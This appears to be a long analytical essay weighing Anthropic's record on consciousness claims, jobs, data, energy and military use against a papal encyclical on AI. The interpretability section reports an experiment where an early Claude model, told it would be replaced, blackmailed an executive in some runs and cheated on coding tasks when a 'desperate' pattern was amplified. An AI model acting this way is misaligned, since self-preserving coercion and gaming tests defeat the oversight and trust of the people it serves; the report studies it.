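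But Amodei published that essay before Leo became pope, and anyone helping with the letter could have read it or met the phrase elsewhere. Saunders himself says that versions of the phrase have circulated among AI safety researchers since the late 2010s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful systems, titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". The claim that nobody fully understands how the models work is even more common. The letter's wording makes it likely that a drafter had read or spoken to people who think about AI as Olah does, but it cannot show that anyone at Anthropic supplied a sentence.

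Saunders admits that nobody has documentary evidence that Anthropic drafted any of the letter, and says that his evidence is not strong enough "to support a literal claim of authorship". Later in the same essay, he writes that Anthropic "helped author" the letter's framing of AI, which needs more evidence than he offers. He also says that the pope built his moral analysis on Olah's findings about emotion-like states, but Leo did the opposite by denying that AI systems have experiences at all.

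Outside help with an encyclical is normal, and Lawler notes in *Infighting in the Roman Curia?* that experts regularly draft papal documents. When reporters asked whether someone had written this encyclical in English, a Vatican official said there was "no original" version. The National Catholic Register's correspondent found this puzzling until he remembered that many people of different nationalities usually contribute to such texts. A phrase could pass through several of them before it reached the pope. Proving that a phrase came from Anthropic would require a draft with the company's suggestions or a drafter willing to say where the phrase came from.

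Anthropic had opportunities to make its case. The Vatican held months of private meetings with Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI before the letter appeared, according to Startmag's *How the Vatican engaged in dialogue with the American Big Tech companies*, which summarises a Politico investigation. TechCentral.ie (2026) describes one occasion when executives from Google, Amazon and Meta met the pope briefly and then spent several hours at the French embassy in Rome with Paolo Ruffini, a senior Vatican communications official. Saunders treats these contacts as a contest to influence the letter, and Anthropic as the winner. If so, Anthropic gained little, because the letter includes the company's favourite metaphor but is otherwise severe on companies like it.

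Quinn's joke assumes that the metaphor helps sell the product. It could help in one way, because a company that "grows" its models may seem less accountable for what they do than one that builds them. But Leo wants someone to be accountable for a system whether or not its makers understand it.

Saunders is more convincing about the phrase's future influence. The phrase is now part of Catholic social teaching, and he expects it to spread through Catholic universities, hospitals and bioethics conferences. He doubts it will reach legislation, since the vocabulary of *Laudato Si'* is still absent from American climate law eleven years later.

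Four months after Saunders's essay, it emerged that Olah had read an advance copy of the letter and been alarmed by it. This is the best evidence against the idea that Anthropic wrote the letter, since he would hardly have been surprised by a text his own company had drafted. It does not rule out an Anthropic source for a phrase in paragraph 98, but it shows that the company did not control what the pope said on the subject Olah cared about most.

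### The near-withdrawal and the lobbying

Olah saw the copy a few days before the launch. Its "strong position against A.I. consciousness" alarmed him so much that he suggested the company withdraw, according to the Times report quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. He went ahead despite the disagreement because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald.

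Olah raised the possibility of AI consciousness mainly in private. Two participants told the Times that at the Vatican, he and his team lobbied the pope's advisers to take it seriously. Hale regards this as the real news in the report, and responds that no frontier lab or billionaire "gets to edit" the Church's doctrine. That may overstate what Olah wanted. He reportedly asked the advisers to keep an open mind, and nobody has reported that he asked them to change the letter. It was probably too late to change it anyway, because Leo had signed it on 15 May, before the delegation arrived.

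Hale also writes that "Leo did not move". The published letter still denies that AI has experiences, but it is not clear that anyone put the case to Leo himself. Dias's sources described the approach to the advisers, but it remains unknown how the advisers responded or whether they passed the argument on.

Olah was much more guarded in the Synod Hall. He listed his team's findings, said "I don't know what that means", and asked for "ongoing discernment". On the nature of the models, he mentioned only a view he shared with the pope, that they remain mysterious even to the people who train them. He did not say that the letter had already given an answer and that he thought it was wrong. Leo did not mention the disagreement either. Both men may have kept quiet out of courtesy, but as a result the audience saw a friendly exchange and did not learn that one speaker had almost stayed away.

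### The research behind Olah's claims

Olah told the audience that his team had found "evidence of introspection" and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He was summarising published experiments, and both claims are narrower than they sound.

The main work on introspection is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. A model like Claude processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. Lindsey identified the pattern of activations that goes with a concept by comparing Claude's activations when the concept came up with those when it did not. He then added that pattern to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation, told Claude that he might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

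In one trial he used the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude replied that it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting. Claude reported the planted thought before it had written anything about shouting, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

The effect was unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and correctly named the planted concept in only about 20% of trials, even when Lindsey chose the best layer and the right strength. It usually missed weak patterns, and strong ones could make its answers confused. When he planted nothing, it almost never claimed to notice a thought, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain its successes.

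In another test, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations from just before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. The model seems to compare what it said with some trace of what it had been about to say. The result also shows that a researcher can easily make it give a false account of itself.

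This is introspection in a limited sense, because the model's report is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause the report. A laptop that warns about its own temperature also reports an internal state, and nobody supposes that it feels hot. Claude's reports are far more flexible, but that flexibility does not show that Claude feels anything. Lindsey himself wrote that the results do not settle whether Claude is conscious.

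Anthropic published its emotion research, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in early April 2026, within days of the first seminar. Its interpretability researchers took 171 words for emotions, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one, and recorded the activation patterns. They looked for the same patterns in other situations. When a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, for example, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became dangerous.

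The researchers next changed the patterns to see how Claude's behavior would change. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. It did so more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate", and less often when they strengthened the one for "calm". Strengthening "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Because the patterns affect what Claude does, the researchers call them "functional emotions".

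The findings do not show that Claude feels desperate. The researchers found the patterns through stories about invented people, and a model that predicts human writing needs some way to represent fear to predict what a frightened person will do. The patterns also mostly follow the passage the model is reading or writing at that moment. If Claude writes about a grieving widow, the pattern for grief can become active because of the widow's grief. This makes it hard to read the findings as evidence that Claude has a lasting mood of its own.

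Olah's wording was accurate, since "functionally mirror" means that the states play a similar role, without implying that anyone feels them. Saunders doubts that people outside the field understood it that way. A listener who hears a scientist at the Vatican mention "joy" and "grief" may well miss the word "functionally".

Better experiments of this kind might not resolve the dispute with the pope, because the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence. Functionalist philosophers believe that a system with the right internal organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. For them, Anthropic's results are a small step towards an answer. Leo's reasons include AI's lack of a body and of growth through relationships, which no measurement of activations could change.

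### Objections from Microsoft and from Catholics

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had warned against this line of thought in August 2025, nine months before the launch. In an essay called *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he predicted "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that imitate consciousness so well that people believe they are conscious. He feared that these people would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He saw no evidence that current models were conscious, and called research into their welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

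Suleyman has an interest too, because his company sells AI and would find obligations towards it expensive. He also argues from the consequences of a belief, which can be bad even if the belief is true. But his worry is close to Leo's warning about the "illusion of a relationship" with a machine. People already confide in chatbots, and some will trust a chatbot more if one of its makers has said in front of the pope that it may have something like joy or fear.

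The Vatican took its position before Anthropic's outreach. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, its note *Antiqua et Nova* stated that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. At the launch, *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny* (Czerny, 2026) included "consciousness and conscience" as one of its three themes. Leo was therefore maintaining an established position, and Olah was asking the Church to reconsider something it had already taught.

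Hale objects to Olah's language as well as his request. Olah had said that the models "are made from us, from our words", and compared the work to bringing a fictional character to life. Hale hears an echo of the Gospel of John, in which the Word "became flesh", and thinks such language has no sincere place in a Christian worldview when it describes a commercial product. He accepts that Olah may not have intended the echo and believes Olah acted in good faith. Hale's complaint about tone is fair, but it has no bearing on whether Claude has experiences.

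The Catholic Herald reports that Olah was interested in how imitating the sacrament of Confession with an AI might influence the model's understanding of itself. For Catholics, Confession requires a person who has sinned and repents, so a machine that could do neither would only be imitating it. An engineer might reply that the imitation could still improve the model's behaviour, as the reminders of its ethical commitments appeared to do. Anthropic can borrow a religious practice for that purpose without believing what the religion teaches about it, which is partly why some religious scholars are uneasy.

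Some Catholics dismissed the question, but Hale describes Charles Camosy, the moral theologian who defended Olah's invitation, as taking it seriously. Camosy has long argued that the Church's teaching on dignity should affect how people treat animals. His view shows that a Catholic can deny that a creature is a person and still think it wrong to make it suffer. The comparison with animals gives Anthropic only limited support, because nobody in this dispute doubts that a dog has a body and feels pain.

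### What the episode suggests about motive

Olah's near-withdrawal is difficult to explain if Anthropic wanted only publicity. He proposed giving up the seat beside the pope, the most valuable thing the Vatican could offer, over a few lines of the letter. He did so in private, where it could not improve his public image. He kept the seat in the end, which limits how much the proposal proves. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic, which tells people its models may have moral status, worried about how it would look at the launch of a document that denies this.

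The lobbying is harder to reconcile with what Olah said from the platform. He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", but according to two participants, the team he came to Rome with was trying to bring the Church's advisers closer to its own view. He had described himself as someone in need of critics, yet on this subject he behaved like an advocate. Persuasion is a normal part of dialogue, and the Vatican had invited him to talk, but because he made the case in private, the scientists and theologians who disagree with him had no chance to answer it.

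It is unclear whether Anthropic would benefit from persuading the Church to take machine consciousness seriously. Claude would sound more remarkable than ordinary software, and the Church would need Anthropic's researchers to explain it. But the Church could also ask awkward questions about a company that creates beings that may be conscious, sells their work and retires them when a newer model is ready. Gebru and her allies would object that the possible suffering of software was getting attention while the data workers who helped train it were still waiting to be heard.

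Dias's report is the best support so far for Karen Hao's early suspicion that Anthropic wanted to capture the Church. It describes an attempt to influence the Church's beliefs, which is different from using its good name as cover. Judging by the published text, the attempt failed. But the advisers Olah's team approached may still help write the Vatican's next documents on AI, and a softer position on AI consciousness in those documents would be the first real sign that the lobbying had worked.

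## How Anthropic's record on work, data and energy compares with the letter

Anthropic made its case about machine consciousness to the Vatican in private. Its record on jobs, books and electricity is much more public, and critics such as Gebru and Merchant had that record in mind when they objected to the company's appearance with the pope.

### Claude and people's jobs

Leo asks companies to protect and create jobs before AI removes them. Anthropic sells Claude mainly to other businesses, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes its lead over OpenAI mostly to its early focus on them. In an article on economic policy, Anthropic says users increasingly delegate whole tasks to Claude. An employer can use the time saved to do more or to employ fewer people.

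Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology argues that a technology designed to replace people is incompatible with the dignity of work. His argument depends partly on whether AI is replacing people, which Anthropic has tried to measure.

In March 2026 Anthropic's economists published a method for estimating how much AI is used in each occupation. They started with a US government database that divides about 800 occupations into tasks, and picked out the tasks that a language model, alone or with other software, could in theory make at least twice as fast. They then checked which of those tasks people were using Claude for at work. Tasks that Claude did by itself counted in full, and tasks that people did with its help counted half. Finally, the economists weighted the tasks by how long workers spend on them.

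Computer programmers had the highest exposure score, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. The most exposed workers earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure, so the people most at risk are unlike the poor industrial workers for whom Leo XIII wrote in 1891.

The economists found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed workers and those with no exposure had barely changed since late 2022. They estimated that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures can miss this group, because someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation to report.

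Dario Amodei's forecasts are much darker. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) traces how they have changed. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was saying that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he again warned of lasting job losses.

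In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not think AI would noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. US unemployment was 4.2% in June. As Lichtenberg points out, McCrory's data undercut the speed and scale of Amodei's original forecast, but that forecast's five-year period does not end until 2030. McCrory and Amodei both think young workers in jobs exposed to AI are the most vulnerable.

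Workers report changes to their tasks more often than job losses. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,021 American adults in early March 2026. About 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job, and 15% said it had let them take on new types of work, according to Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) gives higher figures, 27% and 21%, for employed people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks.

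Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a second survey, from July, that also produced a figure of 20%, but for a different question. Of 1,106 employed adults, one in five said AI had taken over at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. This is closer to displacement, since a contractor may have lost paid work, but Epoch AI warns that replacing tasks does not necessarily mean replacing workers. Another survey's author, writing in Fortune (2026), also found no widespread effect on the labour market, and thought AI's main effect on opportunities so far was to help some workers win promotion.

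None of these surveys separates Claude's effect from that of its competitors, but they suggest that Furlong's objection is, for now, mostly about what AI companies are trying to build. The objection is also stricter than the letter, since Leo welcomes machines that take over menial work and accepts that some jobs will go. He would accept a system that spares programmers an hour of their dullest work each day, but not a general substitute for human labour, which is how Anthropic's chief executive has described AI.

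In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) answers that he warns about lasting job displacement, which he calls "undesirable and dangerous," so that governments and companies have the best chance to adapt. He also says Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with their existing staff instead of cutting jobs, but he gives no figures for how many customers do this.

An AI executive who expects mass unemployment does better to warn people than to keep quiet. But a warning is a less complete answer from Anthropic than from someone who cannot affect the outcome. Anthropic decides what to build and whom to sell it to, so its remedies matter more than its forecasts.

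### Remedies for displaced workers

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework for the United States in June, the month after the encyclical. The company writes that it is "not seeking job displacement" and that "there is dignity in work". It agrees with Leo that financial support is necessary but not sufficient. Its proposals depend on how high unemployment rises:

- At about 5%, the government would extend investment accounts to more Americans, with shares in AI companies as one possible source of funds. It would also top up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs and give tax credits to employers that move staff into new roles.
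- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support people who had exhausted it. Anthropic would also support regulation to slow the pace at which companies displace workers.
- Above any historical peak, it would consider universal basic income, public investment funds and new taxes, possibly including one on AI use. Anthropic says it is ready to pay its "fair share" but not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this case.

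Leo wants companies to act before jobs are lost, whereas Anthropic would support a slowdown only after unemployment had more than doubled. Anthropic argues that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". This is probably true, but it also describes the competition that Leo calls "armed".

The office job losses that Amodei fears most could also become serious before national unemployment reaches the 10% threshold. In September Anthropic released an economic model, which readers can explore in *What will our economic future look like?* In the model's extreme scenario, to which the researchers assign no probability, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 21.5% by 2030, while overall unemployment reaches 11.9%. Anthropic recognises part of this problem with the threshold and asks governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income as well.

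On 10 June, just over two weeks after the launch, Anthropic also announced $200 million for research on helping workers through the disruption, and WBOC, an American broadcaster, reported a further $150 million for a fellowship programme. The research fund will mostly make grants of $5–30 million, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). It may fund trials of guaranteed jobs, long-term basic income and apprenticeships for people whose junior tasks AI has absorbed. One proposed experiment would give workers a role that Olah's speech did not, by comparing AI systems that employers design with workers' organisations against systems that employers impose.

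The two sums total $350 million, less than three days' revenue at the rate Anthropic disclosed in May. The money will fund research and fellowships, and little of it will go directly to people who lose their jobs. DeVaan, a critic who has studied the donations of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She wants governments to do their own research on AI's effects, and the public to decide what the companies owe.

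Anthropic also supports Raise Us, a $500 million effort to prepare workers for an AI economy, as do OpenAI's foundation, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Four states will test measures such as wage insurance and incentives to retrain workers instead of laying them off. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) compares it with narrower schemes from Google, which is spending $50 million on training for skilled trades, and Meta, which is spending $115 million on a course that leads to a guaranteed job in a data centre. Anthropic's commitments are larger and cover more kinds of worker, although Google and Meta are far bigger.

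Retraining may not help much, whoever pays for it. A study of 23 million people in federal programmes, cited by Axios, found that retraining rarely moved them into jobs less exposed to automation. A review published by Anthropic found that programmes run with employers in high-demand industries can raise earnings much more, but attempts to copy them have often failed. The review concluded that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced many workers.

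Anthropic meets one part of Leo's test on work, because it does not treat cash payments as the whole answer. It does not yet meet the demand to protect jobs in advance. Its main proposals depend on governments, its own money goes mostly to research, and it has accepted no limit on selling products that replace staff. Anthropic has been franker about the danger to jobs than its main competitor, OpenAI, but being frank does not protect workers. OpenAI's publications are more cheerful than Amodei's essays and emphasise how AI lets people do work that once belonged to other occupations.

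### Pirated books

Leo condemns companies that take data from people and regions as earlier colonisers took land. The clearest case against Anthropic is that it downloaded more than seven million copies of books from online pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It could have bought or licensed books, but Amodei wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

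Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training Claude on books was lawful "fair use", and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He ruled that fair use did not cover building a permanent library from pirated copies, and he sent that part of the case to trial. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not admit wrongdoing.

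The settlement was the largest publicly reported in a copyright case, but it left out most of the books, though some of the seven million copies were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which many foreign authors never obtain. A writer in Kenya or Peru whose book was in the pirate library would probably have received nothing. Leo's word "colonialism" fits this exclusion better than it fits the treatment of American authors, who could at least go to court.

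Anthropic fails this test for the years in which it took the books. It has since repaired part of the harm, under pressure from a lawsuit. Its competitors are not obviously better. Meta also downloaded books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 another federal judge ruled in Meta's favour on AI training, largely because the authors who sued had argued their case badly.

Payment would not satisfy everything in the letter. Leo counts data and algorithms among the goods that exist for the benefit of all. That could support a broad freedom to learn from books, but the same principle requires that a model built from those books serve people besides its owners.

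### The people who label the data

Gebru wanted the Vatican to work with exploited data workers, and the letter asks companies to treat such people fairly. Little is publicly known about the workers who help train Claude.

Anthropic uses data workers. In 2022 its researchers described hiring 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. In documentation for later models, the company says it hires people through data-work platforms to compare answers and test safety. It says it chooses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices, and that it has standards for workers' wellbeing. These standards are reasonable, but to know whether the platforms follow them, outsiders would need pay rates, the countries where people work and the results of inspections.

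One supplier is Surge AI, an American company that organises freelance workers. In July 2025 Business Insider published a leaked list of websites that people working on Anthropic's models through Surge could and could not use. Two months earlier, workers sued Surge in California, alleging that it wrongly classed them as independent contractors and so denied them pay and benefits. Surge called the suit meritless. The suit was about Surge's practices in general, so it does not show how Surge treated people working on Anthropic's models.

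Anthropic has also reduced its need for people to do some of the most unpleasant work. In a method it introduced in 2022, an AI model uses written principles to judge which answers are harmful, a job that companies had previously given to people. This spares workers from reading disturbing material but also removes paid work, so it fits one half of Leo's chapter on labour and conflicts with the other.

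Karen Hao said in her NPR interview, which Michigan Public republished, that data annotation is one of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States and that lawyers, doctors and scientists increasingly do it. Many, she said, turned to it after AI-driven layoffs in their own fields. She was describing the whole industry, and nobody has established how many such people work on Claude. A laid-off lawyer who writes model answers for a chatbot may earn far more than a labeller in Nairobi, but she is helping to automate her former profession.

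It is therefore impossible to judge how Anthropic's data workers are treated. OpenAI's record is better documented and, in at least one case, bad. In January 2023 Time reported that Sama, an OpenAI contractor, had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. No comparable report about Anthropic has come up in the dispute over the Vatican. That could mean Anthropic's contractors treat workers well, or that journalists have looked less closely at those contractors.

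The letter's prohibition on slavery raises the same difficulty further up the supply chain. Critics have not produced evidence of forced labour behind Claude, but the minerals in its chips pass through many suppliers, and Anthropic rents most of its computing from other companies. Leo's request that people investigate supply chains themselves is very hard to follow in this industry.

### Electricity, water and the SpaceX lease

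In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. It expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. By October 2026 the company had made computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter analysis by Mowshowitz (2026), who expects it to need more.

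Much of this money will pay for electricity, directly or indirectly. Anthropic expected one agreement with Google, announced in October 2025, to provide well over a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Families near data centres worry that the centres' demand for electricity will raise their bills. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to help bring new power generation online. Where new supply was not ready, it would estimate how much its demand had raised local prices and cover the increase. It also promised to cut its consumption when the grid was under strain. Microsoft and OpenAI had announced similar policies a month earlier.

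The promise covers data centres that partners build for Anthropic's own use, but not space the company leases in existing ones. For leased space, Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to deal with its effect on prices.

The contract that critics mention most is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. According to Particle News, it is a monthly lease on SpaceX's Colossus computing clusters. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written for investors, says that a competitor's filing revealed Anthropic's largest known contract, which is apparently this one. SpaceX owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built the first Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

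xAI powered that site partly with gas turbines, and for months it ran many of them without air-pollution permits. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and had long suffered from industrial pollution. Residents and civil rights groups protested, and in July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Anthropic did not install the turbines or run them without permits. It did choose to rent from the company that had, after the complaints were well known, and its rent helps to make the site profitable.

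In his June essay, Amodei wrote that companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices, but called public hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic worries about AI. Hao partly agrees. She told NPR, according to the highlights on Michigan Public, that the protests reflect anger about wealth concentrating while ordinary people struggle to pay their bills. But she treats the data centres as a real part of the harm. Families living downwind of gas turbines have reason to object to the fumes, regardless of their views on the economy.

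Anthropic may eventually offer such communities more. Its research fund is open to projects in which data centres pay continuing returns to local residents, and to investment in places that host data centres. Outside researchers would run these trials, which would not oblige Anthropic to do anything at its own sites.

Anthropic does not appear to have published totals for its carbon emissions or water use. Some competitors have been more open, though their figures are hard to compare. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours and about a quarter of a millilitre of water. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how he calculated it. The French company Mistral published the fullest account, estimating that training one of its large models and running it for 18 months produced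 about 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water.

Leo's letter sets no limit on energy or water use, so no amount of either would automatically put Anthropic in breach of it. Anthropic's promise on electricity prices is a fair attempt to take responsibility, at least at the sites it covers. Outsiders cannot judge the company's wider effect on the environment without figures that it could publish, and the Memphis lease counts against it.

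## How Anthropic's military record compares with the letter

Anthropic and Pope Leo sound most alike on war. Leo's letter forbids leaving lethal decisions to machines. Three months before the letter appeared, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. People who credit the company with principles, including Brian Patrick Green and the Contrarian columnist, usually point to that refusal. But the refusal covered only two uses of Claude, and Anthropic had already agreed to many others.

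### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic worked with the US military before the two fell out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed history. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

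In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei explained in emails that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

According to the American radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could rule out these uses.

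On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the Pentagon's last compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

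The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says it affected customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

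### The court rulings

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Emil Michael had called Anthropic hostile in a memo justifying the designation, but two days later he emailed Amodei saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

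The other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court heard arguments on 19 May, the day after the Vatican announced that Christopher Olah would speak at the launch, and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority held that Anthropic could do this by how it trains each new version of Claude, and that the company's motives did not matter.

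The majority also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

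### What Anthropic did not refuse

Anthropic has been open, even proud, about much of its military work. Amodei refused Hegseth's demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he also wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. According to the California court record, Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. An appeals court order from April, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), states that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024.

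Claude's part in particular operations is less certain. News organisations reported that the military used Claude, through software from the defence contractor Palantir, in the 3 January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Some reports said Anthropic had raised concerns about the Maduro raid with Palantir, but the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in the operation.

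The reports about Iran go further. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American command for the Middle East was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to The Washington Post, a Palantir system that included Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and neither reported that Claude had launched a strike without human approval. If the reports are accurate, the military used Claude to help choose whom and what to attack, and Anthropic's two limits did not prohibit this.

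Anthropic might not know if the military broke those limits. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model the Pentagon is running, and its usage policy for military work is a contractual promise that it cannot enforce technically. This helped the company in court by undercutting the government's fear of sabotage, but it also means that Anthropic and outsiders have to trust the Pentagon to keep to the terms.

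### Comparing the limits with Leo's warnings

*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, the USCCB's guide to the letter, quotes Leo's main warnings, which are that AI speeds up war and makes it "more impersonal", makes violence easier to resort to, and ends up "reducing victims to data". These warnings and his rules on lethal decisions and responsibility cover much more than Anthropic's refusal did.

Anthropic comes closest to the letter on lethal decisions. Both currently rule out weapons that select and kill people without a human decision, but for different reasons. Leo argues that moral judgement is more than calculation, an objection that would apply even to a machine that never missed, and he allows no exceptions. Anthropic objects because today's models make mistakes. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said he had offered to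 work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had been willing to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called the company first.

Anthropic's record matches the letter less closely on responsibility. Leo asks that the military name the person responsible for a lethal decision and keep a record of how it was made. Anthropic's known limits keep a human involved but do not appear to require either step. An officer reviewing hundreds of targets ranked by software may approve them faster than anyone could check them. That would satisfy a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but probably not Leo's standard of human control.

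Neither of Anthropic's limits addresses the threshold for using force. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A company can reasonably believe it should not choose a country's wars. But software that makes an operation quicker to plan can also make it easier to order, which is Leo's concern, and Anthropic leaves that problem entirely to its customer.

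The surveillance limit is also narrower than the letter in that it protects only Americans. Anthropic justifies the limit by citing democratic values and gaps in American law, whereas Leo's concern for human dignity does not depend on citizenship. The letter does not forbid analyzing foreign intelligence, which can save lives. But a Venezuelan or Iranian whose messages end up in a military database is as much at risk of becoming "data" as an American.

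Leo and Amodei differ most in how they describe the contest between countries. Leo wants to free AI from "armed" competition. Amodei began his refusal by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He declined two kinds of work, but he thinks democracies must win the arms race. Leo does not say whether they must, but he does not exempt them from his letter's call to disarm.

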